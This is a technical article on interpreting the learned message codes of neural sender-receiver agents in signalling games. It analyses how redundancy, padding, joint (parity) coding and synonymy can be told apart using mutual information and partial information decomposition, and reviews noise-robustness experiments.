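# Interpreting Learned Communication Protocols When Information Is Redundantly Encoded

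## Communication games and the problem of reading their messages

Emergent communication is a branch of machine learning in which neural networks (programs whose behaviour depends on numerical weights adjusted during training) develop their own code because a shared task rewards them for exchanging information. Researchers supply the task and a set of symbols, but no dictionary or grammar. The symbols have no meaning at the start of training, as Lazaridou and Baroni point out in their survey *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020), and acquire it only as the networks repeat the task. When training ends, the researchers have two networks that cooperate well, but nobody can read the messages they exchange, such as 41 7 7.

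Interpreting such a code means working out which part of a message conveys which fact about the input. This is harder when the networks encode the same fact in several places, because a method that examines one place at a time may miss the fact or count it more than once. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) lists the interpretability of emergent codes as a major open challenge and argues that opaque messages between agents undermine trust and accountability.

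The basic scenario comes from a signalling game that the philosopher David Lewis described in 1969. *ReferentialGym* (Denamganaï and Walker, 2020) treats that game as the origin of the whole family. One player observes a state of the world and sends a signal, the other acts on the signal, and both want the same outcome. In the versions discussed here, both players are neural networks, called the sender and the receiver (or, in some papers, the speaker and the listener). The format is very common. *ELCC* (Boldt and Mortensen, 2024), a collection of recorded emergent codes, counts 43 papers that use minor variations of it, in a review it describes as non-exhaustive.

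*Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation* (Vanderplaetse, Siebert and Dupont, 2026) defines a vocabulary as a finite, non-empty set of items and a message as a finite sequence of those items. Each item is a symbol, and each place in the sequence is a position, so the message 5 2 5 has three positions and two distinct symbols. An attribute is a property of the object under discussion, such as its colour or shape, that takes one of several values.

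### One round of each game

In a reconstruction game, the receiver must rebuild the sender's input from the message alone. Suppose objects have two attributes, colour and shape, with four possible values each. The sender receives (red, square) as two four-digit strings, such as 1000 for red and 0100 for square, where the position of the 1 marks the value. It then sends a message of fixed length, such as 3 1 5. From this message, the receiver assigns a probability to each of the four values of each attribute. If it assigns 0.9 to red and 0.8 to square, the loss (the penalty that training tries to reduce) is the average of −ln 0.9 and −ln 0.8, about 0.16. The loss would be zero if the receiver assigned a probability of 1 to both correct values.

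Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2020), in *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages*, used this design with two to four attributes and up to 100 values for each. Their sender produces the message one symbol at a time, taking each symbol as input before it produces the next, and their receiver processes the entire message before it answers. This architecture does not tie particular positions in the message to particular attributes. With large input sets, the pairs learned the game only when there were more possible messages than inputs, and the smallest ratio of messages to inputs that worked averaged 5.9.

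In a referential game, the receiver chooses among candidates. *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language* (Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni, 2016) brought deep networks into the field with a version that uses two photographs, for example of a dog and a car. The sender sees both photographs, with the target marked, and sends a single symbol. The receiver gets the symbol and the same two photographs in random order, and picks one. Both networks get a reward of 1 if the choice is correct and 0 if it is wrong.

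Havrylov and Titov (2017) made the game harder in *Emergence of Language with Multi-agent Games*. Their sender has access only to the target, the receiver must find it among 127 distractors, and the message is a string of up to 14 symbols from a vocabulary of 10,000. Two symbols alone allow 100 million different messages, while the training set has roughly 74,000 images. They observed that the sender used this extra capacity to encode the same content in more than one way, which they compare to paraphrase.

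### Training through a discrete channel

Networks normally learn by backpropagation, which computes how a small change in each weight would change the loss. Discrete symbols break that computation, because a sender emits either symbol 3 or symbol 4, with nothing in between. *EGG* (Kharitonov, Chaabouni and colleagues, 2019), a software toolkit for these games, supports the two usual workarounds.

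REINFORCE is a trial-and-error method. The sender samples a message, the pair plays the round, and the algorithm adjusts the sender's weights to make that message more probable if the result beat the recent average and less probable if it fell short. The gradient is the loss multiplied by the gradient of the message's log-probability, averaged over sampled messages. This estimate is noisy, and long messages have far too many possibilities to sample well.

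Gumbel-Softmax replaces the hard choice during training with a blend of all the symbols. If the sender gives symbol i the probability pᵢ, the weight of that symbol in the blend is

yᵢ = exp((log pᵢ + gᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((log pⱼ + gⱼ)/τ),

where each g is a random draw from the Gumbel distribution and τ is a temperature. As τ approaches zero, the blend approaches a single symbol. The loss now varies smoothly with the sender's weights and backpropagation works again. A blend can carry much more information than a symbol, however, and Havrylov and Titov saw success drop by up to 20% when they trained on blends and tested on real symbols. Their remedy, the straight-through variant, sends a real symbol forward and uses the blend only to compute gradients. REINFORCE usually needed about five times as many updates.

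### What the reward asks for

Mutual information measures, in bits, how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. For an attribute A and a symbol S it is

I(A;S) = H(A) − H(A|S),

where H(A), the entropy of A, is the uncertainty before reading the symbol and H(A|S) is the average uncertainty afterwards. Let an object be red or blue with equal probability, so that H(A) is one bit. If the sender always writes 1 for red and 0 for blue, the symbol leaves no doubt and the mutual information is one bit. If the sender tosses a coin, the uncertainty remains at one bit and the mutual information is zero. A sender that follows the rule three times out of four lands much closer to the coin than one might guess: the remaining uncertainty is 0.81 bits, and the symbol conveys only 0.19.

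Rita, Pietquin and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Communication*, proved that the loss of a reconstruction game splits into two terms. The first is H(X|M), the uncertainty about the object X that remains once the message M is known. Since H(X|M) = H(X) − I(X;M) and the game fixes H(X), reducing this term means raising the mutual information between objects and whole messages. The term reaches zero when every message refers to a unique object. The second term measures how far the receiver falls short of the best possible receiver for that sender.

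Neither term includes message positions or human concepts. If the messages of a perfect code were randomly reassigned to different objects, the first term would stay at zero as long as no two objects shared a message. The second term does push the sender towards codes that its receiver can learn, and Rita and colleagues found that codes became more structured once they controlled overfitting between the two networks. Learning can therefore produce some structure, but that structure suits a network, not necessarily a human reader, and the pressure towards it fades as the receiver approaches its optimum.

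In *How agents see things*, Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018) showed how far this freedom can go by training networks on the two-photograph game and then replacing the photographs with random noise. The pairs still succeeded in 95% of rounds, where guessing would give 50%. Swapping the target and the distractor changed the sender's preferred symbol in more than 99% of noise pairs, which suggests that the sender was comparing low-level properties of the two images. A symbol in this code has no stable translation such as "dog". *The emergence of visual semantics through communication games* (2021) describes the extreme case as a system that merely learns hashes of the images, strings that identify an input without describing it. A code can also be informative but opaque. In *The Efficiency Attenuation Phenomenon* (2026), a classifier trained to predict an agent's situation from its symbols was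 right 58% of the time, against 25% by chance and 100% for a protocol designed by hand.

### Contained, used, credited

Asking what a position in a message "means" combines three questions, which a three-symbol message is enough to separate. Suppose the sender writes 7 7 7 for red and 2 2 2 for blue, both colours are equally likely, and the receiver goes by the majority of the three symbols.

Each position contains one bit, which is the whole colour. Editing single positions doesn't reveal that the receiver uses this information, because it still outputs red when any one 7 is changed to a 2. Changing two flips the answer. How much credit each position deserves for the correct answer depends on the method. Adding up the information gives three bits of credit for a one-bit fact, while adding up the effects of single edits gives none. An equal split gives each position a third, which produces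 a sensible total, but someone has to choose and defend that rule.

A different receiver might read only the first position. The messages would be the same and every position would still contain one bit, but this receiver would use only the first, so it would be odd to say the others contribute anything. Both receivers earn a perfect reward, so an observer cannot tell from the messages or the score which one is in use.

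Trained networks do produce information that goes unused. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe et al., 2019), pairs of agents exchanged messages, with no penalty for sending them, before choosing actions in a game with random payoffs. The messages predicted the sender's own next action, with a mutual information of 0.202 in the smallest games. When every message was replaced by a random one before delivery during training, so that receivers could learn nothing from them, the mutual information was still 0.198. The correlation came from the architecture, which used the same internal features to produce both the action and the message. With separate networks for the two, it fell to 0.028. Lowe and colleagues use "positive signalling" for messages that correlate with what the sender observes or does, and "positive listening" for messages that influence the receiver's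 behaviour. Their agents showed positive signalling with almost no positive listening.

To test for listening, researchers change the message and record how the other agent's action probabilities shift. The survey *Emergent Language* (2024) considers this measure, called the causal influence of communication, a direct one, and considers it inadequate to measure only the drop in reward when the channel is removed. This is partly because a blank message may disrupt a network simply because none appeared in training.

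Whether the receiver uses a symbol can also depend on the rest of the message, so classifying a position as used or unused can be wrong for some messages. Kharitonov and colleagues trained a sender and receiver to transmit images of handwritten digits using two symbols from a vocabulary of ten, then examined the images the receiver produced for all 100 possible messages. The receiver ignored the second symbol when the first was 4 or 8, but when the first was 7, it drew the digit 1 at an angle that depended on the second symbol.

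The most instructive case is a code that Chaabouni and colleagues analyzed by hand. Each object had two attributes with 100 possible values each, and each message had three positions, each holding one of 100 symbols. They first computed the mutual information between each position and each attribute. Then they shuffled symbols between messages, either at every position except one or at only one position, and gave the resulting messages to the trained receiver. They used only messages that the receiver had decoded correctly before the shuffling.

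| Position | Information about attribute 1 / attribute 2 | Accuracy with only this position intact | Accuracy with only this position shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 / 2.01 | 1% / 3% | 89% / 69% |
| 2 | 0.19 / 4.16 | 1% / 68% | 100% / 3% |
| 3 | 4.44 / 0.13 | 89% / 1% | 1% / 100% |

The information values are consistent with natural-logarithm units, in which complete knowledge of a 100-valued attribute is about 4.6. Positions 2 and 3 are easy to interpret because each mostly encodes one attribute. Position 1 is harder. It contains enough information about attribute 2 to narrow 100 equally likely values to the equivalent of about 13, yet the receiver gets almost nothing right when only position 1 is intact. The last column shows that position 1 still matters, since shuffling it lowers accuracy on attribute 2 by 31 points. Chaabouni and colleagues traced this effect to ambiguity. Position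 2 uses only 96 symbols for 100 values, and position 1 helps to identify the value when the symbol in position 2 is not enough.

### Why these codes make good test cases

These analyses are possible because the experimenter controls much of the setup. The inputs come from a list of attributes, so the experimenter has a full record of the facts each message might convey. In a reconstruction game, all information from sender to receiver passes through one narrow channel. The experimenter can also edit a message and replay it to the same frozen receiver any number of times. The three-position code above has only a million possible messages and 10,000 inputs, which a computer can process easily.

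*Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) seems too optimistic in claiming that the standard tools (mutual information, classifiers trained on internal states, ablation, intervention) suffice in minimal environments. Chaabouni and colleagues examined a second code from the same game, just as successful on new inputs, in which all three positions carried similar amounts of information about both attributes. Shuffling any one position reduced accuracy on the full object to 8% or less. Although they had every measurement they wanted, they still called the code's use of position inscrutable.

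A trained code comes with no record of what its messages mean. Vanderplaetse and colleagues note that only the vocabulary exists before training, while the rules for building and understanding messages form during it, and that interpreting the result still takes a good deal of manual analysis. Lazaridou and Baroni liken interpretation to linguistic fieldwork among aliens, where one cannot even be sure how to divide a message into words. An experimenter can check whether a proposed reading predicts the receiver's response to an edited message, but if two readings predict the same responses to every edit tried so far, the experimenter has no reference to show which is right.

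## What redundancy is, and how it differs from padding and joint coding

A message is redundant about an attribute when the same information about that attribute is available from more than one position. A message full of repeated symbols may still encode each fact only once, and one that looks random can encode the same fact twice. Four small codes show the differences exactly.

### Four codes for the same object

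Each object has a colour C and a shape S. C is 0 for red and 1 for blue, and S is 0 for square and 1 for circle. All four objects are equally common. A message has four positions, m₁ to m₄, each holding a 0 or a 1. m₄ always holds the shape, and the receiver reads it from there. The protocols differ only in how they handle colour.

In the voted-copies code, the sender writes (C, C, C, S), so a blue square is 1 1 1 0, and the receiver determines colour by taking the majority of the first three symbols. The ignored-copies code has the same messages, but its receiver reads colour from position 1 and ignores positions 2 and 3. In the padding code, the sender writes (C, 0, 0, S), using the two zeros to fill the fixed length, and the receiver again reads colour from position 1.

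The parity code uses the exclusive-or operation, written ⊕, which gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they are equal. The sender tosses two coins, r₁ and r₂, and writes (r₁, r₂, C ⊕ r₁ ⊕ r₂, S). For a blue object (C = 1) with r₁ = 1 and r₂ = 0, the third symbol is 1 ⊕ 1 ⊕ 0 = 0, so the message begins 1 0 0. The receiver applies ⊕ to the first three symbols. The coin tosses cancel out, and the result, 1 ⊕ 0 ⊕ 0 = 1, means blue.

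The table lists the mutual information with colour, in bits, for each position and for the message as a whole.

| Code | Message | m₁ | m₂ | m₃ | m₄ | Sum | Whole message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voted copies | (C, C, C, S) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Ignored copies | (C, C, C, S) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Padding | (C, 0, 0, S) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Parity | (r₁, r₂, C ⊕ r₁ ⊕ r₂, S) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

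All four codes convey colour perfectly, as the last column shows. Adding up the information about colour at each position gives the correct total, one bit, only for padding. The sum is three bits for the copy codes and zero for the parity code, where the third symbol is 0 or 1 equally often whatever the colour. Even a reader who sees two of the parity code's first three symbols learns nothing about colour, because the missing one could be 0 or 1.

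The two copy codes have identical rows because they differ only in their receivers. Redundancy, defined as availability, is therefore the same in both.

### Dividing information into parts

Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, proposed one set of terms for all of these cases. Their partial information decomposition divides the information that two positions give about an attribute A into four parts. Redundant information, R, is available from either position alone. Unique information, U₁ or U₂, is available from only one position. Joint information, J, which Williams and Beer call synergy, is available only from both positions together. Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026), in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, use two letters to illustrate the difference between joint and redundant information. The message is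 joint if one letter is encrypted and the other explains how to decrypt it, and redundant if both contain the same plain text.

The parts add up to quantities that an experimenter can measure:

I(A;m₁) = R + U₁

I(A;m₂) = R + U₂

I(A;m₁,m₂) = R + U₁ + U₂ + J

These are three equations with four unknowns, so ordinary mutual information cannot settle the division. Someone has to define one of the parts, and Williams and Beer chose R. They start from the information that a position gives about one particular value a of the attribute,

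I(A=a;m) = Σₘ p(m|a) [log₂ 1/p(a) − log₂ 1/p(a|m)],

where the sum runs over the symbols that can stand at that position. The first logarithm is the surprise of the value a before reading the symbol and the second is the surprise afterwards, so the formula gives the average drop in surprise. For each value they take whichever position gives less, and they average these minima over the values:

R = Σₐ p(a) min[I(A=a;m₁), I(A=a;m₂)].

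They call this measure I_min. For positions 1 and 2 of the voted copies, reading either position reduces the surprise of red from one bit to zero, and the same holds for blue. The minimum reduction is one bit for each colour, so R = 1 and the other parts are zero. In the padding code, position 2 gives no information about either colour, so R = 0 and U₁ = 1. In the parity code, one source can be position 3 and the other can be positions 1 and 2 read as a block. Each source alone gives zero bits and the two together give one, so J = 1.

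An ordinary-looking code can combine redundant, unique and joint information. Suppose an object is red, green or blue with equal probability. The sender uses position 1 to mark whether it is blue and position 2 to mark whether it is green, so red is 0 0, green is 0 1 and blue is 1 0. Each position gives 0.918 bits about colour, and both together give log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits. Williams and Beer work through a distribution of this form and find 0.585 bits of redundant information, because either position reduces three candidates to at most two. They also find a third of a bit unique to each position, since only position 1 always settles whether the object is blue and only position 2 always settles whether it is green. The remaining third of a bit is joint, because a reader needs both symbols to be certain of red.

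### What a subtraction hides

It is tempting to avoid the fourth unknown by adding the two single-position values and subtracting the value for the pair. Putting the parts into that expression gives

I(A;m₁) + I(A;m₂) − I(A;m₁,m₂) = (R + U₁) + (R + U₂) − (R + U₁ + U₂ + J) = R − J.

This quantity is the co-information. With the opposite sign it is the interaction information, which neuroscientists have widely used to measure synergy. *Redundancy and synergy in dual decompositions of mutual information gain* (2016) describes it as the traditional way to quantify redundancy and synergy at once. The co-information works well for pure cases, giving +1 for two copies, 0 for a symbol and its padding, and −1 for the parity code with positions 1 and 2 taken as a block.

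A mixed case defeats it. Let the attribute have four equally likely values, written as two bits, A = (a, b), and let each position hold one of four symbols, also written as two bits. With a coin toss r, the sender writes

m₁ = (a, r) and m₂ = (a, b ⊕ r).

Position 1 contains a and a useless coin flip, so it reveals one bit. Position 2 contains a and a scrambled version of b, so it also reveals one bit. Together they reveal both a and b, which is two bits. The subtraction gives 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, the same result as for padding, even though the sender writes a twice and splits b across the two positions, because one bit of redundancy cancels one bit of joint coding. *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) includes a test case with this structure, and both I_min and the paper's own measure assign that case one bit of redundancy. Williams and Beer found the same cancellation in a three-valued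 example, where half a bit of redundancy cancels half a bit of joint coding.

With three positions, interaction information no longer distinguishes even complete repetition from complete joint coding. It equals the interaction information of the attribute and the first two positions when the third is known, minus its value when the third is unknown. In the voted copies, knowing the third symbol leaves no uncertainty about colour, so the first term is 0. The second term is −1, the value for two plain copies, so the result is +1. In the parity code, knowing the third symbol turns the first two into a two-position parity code, so the first term is +1. Without the third symbol, the first two carry no information about colour, so the second term is 0 and the result is again +1. Williams and Beer derived this, and *Partial Information Decomposition*, a documentation page for the information-theory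 software library dit, confirms it with a computed value of 1.0 in both cases.

### The dispute over the right measure

R therefore has to be measured separately, and researchers disagree about how. The disagreement began with a simple code in which the message is (C, S), with colour in position 1 and shape in position 2. The two positions seem to repeat nothing, yet I_min assigns them one bit of redundant information about the whole object. This is because reading either position alone reduces four candidate objects to two, so each position gives one bit about every object, and the minimum is one bit. I_min also assigns the code one bit of joint information, so both values are the same as for the mixed code above.

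*A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* gives zero as the expected redundancy for this "two-bit copy" and proposes a measure that returns zero. As Liardi and colleagues summarize the objection, I_min compares amounts of information and ignores whether the content is the same. This objection led to two requirements. The first, the identity property, is that the redundancy of two sources about the pair they form should equal their mutual information. *A Novel Approach to the Partial Information Decomposition* (2019) also gives a weaker version, independent identity, which only requires that independent sources have zero redundancy about their own pair.

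The argument for a value above zero treats the objects' labels as arbitrary. Renaming the four objects A, B, C and D removes "colour" and "shape" from the problem without changing any probability. For any given object, each position rules out two of the other three, and both positions rule out the one that differs in both colour and shape. Excluding one object of four provides log₂(4/3), or 0.415 bits, of information. *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* (Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues, 2025) reports that a measure based on such shared exclusions returns this value. *On extractable shared information* (2017) takes a middle position, citing a game-theoretic example in which independent variables share some information but also recording the view that a full bit is too much.

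Strengthening an earlier theorem, Matthias and colleagues proved that no redundancy measure can meet three requirements at once when there are three or more sources: no part may be negative, renaming values may not change the result, and independent identity must hold. Their counterexample amounts to the message (C, S, C ⊕ S). Each position gives one bit about the object, three bits in all, but the object contains only two bits. If no part is negative, at least two positions must therefore share some information. But any two positions are independent and determine the third, so the object is a renamed version of that pair, and independent identity sets their redundancy to zero. This holds for every pair, which contradicts the requirement that at least two positions share information.

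Matthias and colleagues regard invariance under renaming as the hardest requirement to give up, because uncertainty about tomorrow's temperature should not depend on whether the thermometer shows Celsius or Fahrenheit. Liardi and colleagues are more open to dropping it if the meaning of the values matters. They count at least 19 approaches to the decomposition and find no consensus. Of the 19 measures they compare, 13 satisfy independent identity.

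Practical limits narrow the choice of measure further. *A Novel Approach to the Partial Information Decomposition* points out that some measures work only for two sources, and that one gives zero whenever every combination of values has some chance of occurring. The latter would be useless for a sender that samples its symbols and occasionally produces any of them.

### When the choice of measure does not matter

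For many questions about messages, this dispute has no effect. Matthias and colleagues show that if no part is negative, redundancy between two positions must lie within limits that ordinary mutual information sets:

I(A;m₁) + I(A;m₂) − I(A;m₁,m₂) ≤ R ≤ min[I(A;m₁), I(A;m₂)].

For positions 1 and 2 of the voted copies and the attribute colour, the lower limit is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 and the upper limit is also 1. Both limits are 0 for padding and for any two positions of the parity code. Every measure without negative parts must agree on these values. Such measures can disagree about the two-bit copy, where the limits are 0 and 1, but only when the question concerns the whole object. About colour alone, the code (C, S) has a redundancy of exactly 0. An experimenter who built the objects from known attributes can ask about one attribute at a time, which is usually more useful than asking about the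 whole object.

The limits also apply to trained codes. In the three-position code that Chaabouni and colleagues analyzed by hand, positions 1 and 2 had 2.01 and 4.16 units of information about attribute 2. Together they cannot exceed the 4.61 units that the attribute contains, so the redundancy between them is at least 2.01 + 4.16 − 4.61 = 1.56. If the published values are accurate, more than three quarters of the information position 1 contains about attribute 2 is also available from position 2. At most 0.45 units are new, and these can help when the symbol in position 2 is ambiguous. The limits are looser for the three-colour code, at 0.25 and 0.92 bits, so the 0.585 bits that I_min gives is one of several defensible values.

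### Copies spread over several positions

Redundancy can also involve groups of positions. In the message (C, S, C ⊕ S), the mutual information with colour is 1, 0 and 0 for the three positions, the same as for C followed by two padding symbols. But a reader who loses position 1 can still compute the colour from the other two. The single-position values don't show this second copy of the colour. The decomposition has a separate part for information available either from position 1 or from positions 2 and 3 together. If we treat positions 2 and 3 as one block, the lower and upper limits for R are both one bit.

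The number of such parts grows quickly with message length. Two positions give four parts, three give 18, and four give 166, but with four positions an experimenter can measure only 15 mutual-information values. For eight positions, Williams and Beer put the number of parts above 5 × 10²². They expect the ordering among the parts to allow shortcuts, but a complete decomposition remains realistic only for very short messages. For longer messages, an experimenter has to choose in advance which positions or blocks to compare, and may miss a copy in an unexpected combination.

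### Repetitive strings

The word "redundancy" has an older meaning in information theory, which concerns the string of symbols and not what the string is about. Shannon redundancy is the share of a channel's capacity that a source leaves unused:

1 − H(M)/H_max,

where H(M) is the entropy of the messages and H_max is the entropy they would have if every possible string were equally likely. Klamra, Keur and Alhama (2025), in *Noise May Drown Out Words but Foster Compositionality*, cite Shannon's estimate of about 50% for English at the level of letters.

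Padding raises Shannon redundancy. The two-symbol message (C, S) uses all four possible strings equally often, so its redundancy is 0%. Inserting two zeros leaves the entropy at two bits but doubles the capacity to four, which raises the redundancy to 50%. The voted copies also carry two bits in four positions, so their redundancy is 50%. In the parity code, all 16 strings are equally likely, so the redundancy is 0%.

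A cruder version, which uses only the overall frequency of each symbol, ranks the codes in the wrong order. It gives 0% to the voted copies, which contain as many zeros as ones, and 19% to the padding code, in which three out of four symbols are zeros.

The difference matters because people often want redundancy to protect against errors. If the channel erases position 1, the receiver of the voted copies can still recover the colour from positions 2 and 3, but the receiver of the padded message has lost it. Klamra and colleagues report a redundancy per symbol for the messages of trained agents, but a figure that depends only on the symbols cannot show whether the unused capacity contains copies or filler.

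### Several forms for one meaning

Synonymy means that a sender has more than one way to express the same thing. Klamra and colleagues give "How old are you?" and "What is your age?" as an example of redundancy in human language. The language does have a spare way to ask the question, but each sentence expresses it only once, and a listener who misses the word "age" gets no help from the fact that the speaker could have used the other sentence. The paraphrases that Havrylov and Titov observed in their agents' messages are also evidence of synonymy, and do not show that any single message expresses a fact twice.

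*Morpheme Induction for Emergent Language* (Boldt and Mortensen, 2025) measures synonymy as the entropy across forms for a given meaning. Over the first three positions of the codes above, this entropy is zero for the voted copies, where red is always 0 0 0 and blue always 1 1 1. It is two bits for the parity code, because red can be 0 0 0, 0 1 1, 1 0 1 or 1 1 0 with equal probability. The parity code therefore has the most synonymy but no redundancy between its positions.

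| Code | Redundancy about colour, positions 1 and 2 | Shannon redundancy | Synonymy for colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voted or ignored copies | 1 bit | 50% | 0 bits |
| Padding | 0 bits | 50% | 0 bits |
| Parity | 0 bits | 0% | 2 bits |

Trained agents produce many synonyms. Boldt and Mortensen analyzed codes from five game settings with an algorithm that pairs recurring strings of symbols with meanings. They found that synonymy, the entropy across forms for a given meaning, was between 1.04 and 2.99. If these values are in bits, they correspond to roughly two to eight equally common forms for each meaning. Polysemy, the entropy across meanings for a given form, was lower in every setting, between 0.58 and 1.64. They attribute the gap to the training objective, which penalizes ambiguous messages but not inefficient ones. Their estimates depend on the algorithm dividing messages correctly.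 The artificial languages they generated to test it also included "noise forms", symbols that correspond to no meaning and so are padding.

### Correlated attributes

Sometimes the repetition comes from the objects rather than the code. Suppose that 90% of blue objects are circles and 90% of red objects are squares, and that the two colours are still equally common. In the padding code (C, 0, 0, S), position 4 now gives 0.53 bits about colour, although the sender writes only the shape there. The limits on R for positions 1 and 4 are both 0.53 bits, so every measure without negative parts gives 0.53 bits of redundancy. That result is statistically correct, since a receiver could guess the colour from the shape and be right 90% of the time, but it doesn't show that the sender habitually encodes colour twice.

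An experimenter can separate the two by giving the trained sender new objects whose colours and shapes vary independently. Position 4 then carries no information about colour, while real copies still do. This test works only if the sender treats unfamiliar combinations the same way as familiar ones, and if such combinations exist. Klamra and colleagues, for example, use a dataset that describes 503 real concepts with 594 yes-or-no attributes, and they point out that these attributes depend on one another. A random mixture of them would usually not describe any real concept.

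Synthetic objects avoid most of this, but not automatically. The second dataset has six shapes and eight colours, which make 48 combinations. Klamra and colleagues train on 36 of them, each equally often, and keep the other 12 for testing. If those 12 are spread as evenly as possible, a training object's colour gives about 0.4 bits of information about its shape, because some pairs never occur. A position that encodes only shape will then also appear to encode some information about colour.

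## When trained agents repeat information

Training rewards a sender when its receiver can act on the message, regardless of how many times the message repeats a fact. If the channel has more positions than the task needs, the sender can repeat facts without reducing its reward. Repetition can increase the reward when the channel loses symbols, because another copy of the fact may still arrive.

Two groups tested the second possibility in 2025 and disagreed. Vital, Sardinha and Melo (2025), in *Implicit Repair with Reinforcement Learning in Emergent Communication*, concluded that agents add redundancy to cope with noise. Klamra and colleagues expected the same result, but their agents' messages became no more redundant. Some levels of noise did make the messages more compositional, meaning that parts of the message corresponded more closely to parts of the object's description.

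### Long messages with little information

Even without noise, trained senders use more symbols than they need. In *Anti-efficient Encoding in Emergent Communication*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2019) gave a sender a thousand inputs, some far more common than others, and allowed it up to 30 symbols per message. Human languages tend to have short words for common things, but the trained senders used their longest messages for the most common inputs unless training penalized length. The extra symbols could have repeated information or been padding. In *LazImpa*, Rita, Chaabouni and Dupoux (2020) later replaced symbols one at a time to find which positions in such codes are informative.

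Another result seems to contradict this one. In *Entropy Minimization in Emergent Languages* (2020), Kharitonov, Chaabouni and colleagues showed a sender an eight-bit number, some bits of which the receiver already knew. The sender could have transmitted all eight bits every time, but the trained messages contained little more information than the receiver was missing. Klamra and colleagues, citing that work, note that the pressure towards low entropy is stronger when the Gumbel-Softmax temperature is low.

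Long messages and low information are compatible because entropy counts each fact only once. For three copies of a colour,

H(m₁,m₂,m₃) = H(m₁) + H(m₂|m₁) + H(m₃|m₁,m₂) = 1 + 0 + 0 = 1 bit.

The second copy adds no entropy because a reader can predict it from the first, so even thirty copies would have an entropy of one bit. The pressure does discourage variation that the task doesn't need, such as the coin tosses in the parity code, which uses three bits of entropy to convey one bit of colour.

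Low entropy can even favour redundancy. If a message must fill ten positions while its total entropy stays low, most positions must either hold constant padding or be largely predictable from the others. Predictable symbols that vary with the object copy or combine the symbols in other positions. Finding that a message carries little information therefore doesn't show how many times the message encodes that information.

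### Noise as a reason to repeat

Suppose a channel erases each symbol with probability p. A colour written k times is lost only if every copy is erased, which has probability pᵏ. At p = 0.25, the chance of losing the colour falls from 25% with one copy to about 6% with two and under 2% with three. At p = 0.05, a second copy lowers that chance by less than five percentage points, and its position might be more useful for another attribute.

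The kind of noise also matters. An erasure leaves a visible gap, so a receiver that gets "1 ?" from two copies still knows the colour. If the channel replaces a symbol with another from the vocabulary, the receiver may get "1 0" and cannot tell which copy is wrong, so it needs three copies and a majority vote. Deletion removes the symbol and closes the gap. If the channel deletes one symbol from the voted-copies message (C, C, C, S) and the receiver gets 1 1 1, the object is certainly blue, but the final 1 could be either the shape or the third copy of the colour with the shape missing.

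Earlier studies used replacement noise or sound, and their results were mixed. In *Catalytic Role of Noise and Necessity of Inductive Biases in the Emergence of Compositional Communication*, Kuciński and colleagues (2021) applied noise to the sender's symbol probabilities, so that one symbol could turn into another. According to Klamra and colleagues' summary, moderate noise promoted compositional codes. Kuciński and colleagues also prove that training with noise converges to a compositional code under certain conditions, though the effect may depend on messages of fixed length.

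In *On the Relationship between Zipf's Law of Abbreviation and Interfering Noise in Emergent Languages*, Ueda and Washio (2021) mainly asked whether common messages become short, but they also reported that noise in the channel strengthened redundancy. Vital and colleagues describe this noise as adversarial because it gives the receiver other plausible messages in place of the real one. Eloff and colleagues (2021) had a sender convey attributes as sound over a noisy channel, and longer sequences led to redundancy in that setup too.

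### Accuracy after erasure

In the game that Vital and colleagues designed, the sender describes a photograph from ImageNet, a large public image collection, using ten symbols from a vocabulary of 20. The channel replaces each symbol, independently and with a fixed probability, with a marker meaning "unknown". The receiver then tries to pick out the photograph from up to 1,024 candidates in training and 4,096 in testing. Both networks learn by REINFORCE, and their only feedback is a reward of 1 for the right photograph and −1 for a wrong one. The sender receives no information about which symbols the channel replaced.

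They inferred redundancy in the messages from how well the receiver handled erasures, rather than measuring it. The first two rows of the table show why the inference looks strong. All figures are for 4,096 candidates, after training with 1,024.

| Receiver and test condition | Sender trained without noise | Sender trained with erasure probability 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original receiver, nothing erased | 97% | 97% |
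| Original receiver, erasure probability 0.5 | 6% | 68% |
| New receiver, noisy images, nothing erased | 88% | 85% |
| New receiver, noisy images, erasure probability 0.5 | 36% | 41% |

Training with noise did not reduce accuracy when the channel was clean, and it greatly improved accuracy when the channel was noisy. In a second test, the researchers erased a fixed number of symbols. The pair trained with noise was about 75% accurate with five of its ten symbols missing, roughly the same as the pair trained without noise when it was missing one. For pairs trained without noise, erasing the first symbol could lower accuracy by about ten percentage points more than erasing any other.

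However, these comparisons change two things at once. Noise during training may teach the sender to repeat information, but it also teaches the receiver to work from incomplete messages. A receiver trained on a clean channel has never encountered the "unknown" marker, so it may fail on a damaged message even if the remaining symbols contain everything it needs.

The last two rows of the table separate the two effects better. For these, Vital and colleagues froze each sender and trained a new receiver on its messages, with the same erasures in training and testing. With half the symbols erased, accuracy on the noise-free sender's messages rose from 6% to 36%, while the noise-trained sender's messages gave 41%. Training both receivers on damaged messages therefore cut the noise-trained sender's lead from 62 points to five. On a collection of celebrity faces, the new receivers reached 26% with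 the noise-free sender and 31% with the noise-trained one.

The two pairs of rows are not fully comparable, because the new receivers learned from correct answers instead of rewards, trained for far fewer steps, and were given images with added random noise. Vital and colleagues attribute the small gap to this image noise, which they say leaves little room for robust messages to help. That explanation seems incomplete, because receivers still reached 88% and 85% with the same image noise and no erasures. Most of the loss came from the erased symbols, and the two senders' messages withstood the erasures almost equally well.

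The amount of noise in training also made little difference. Pairs trained with erasure probabilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 performed similarly at each test level. If senders added copies in proportion to the risk of erasure, the pairs trained at 0.75 should have been clearly better when three quarters of the symbols were missing, but they were only slightly better.

### How much the halves must share

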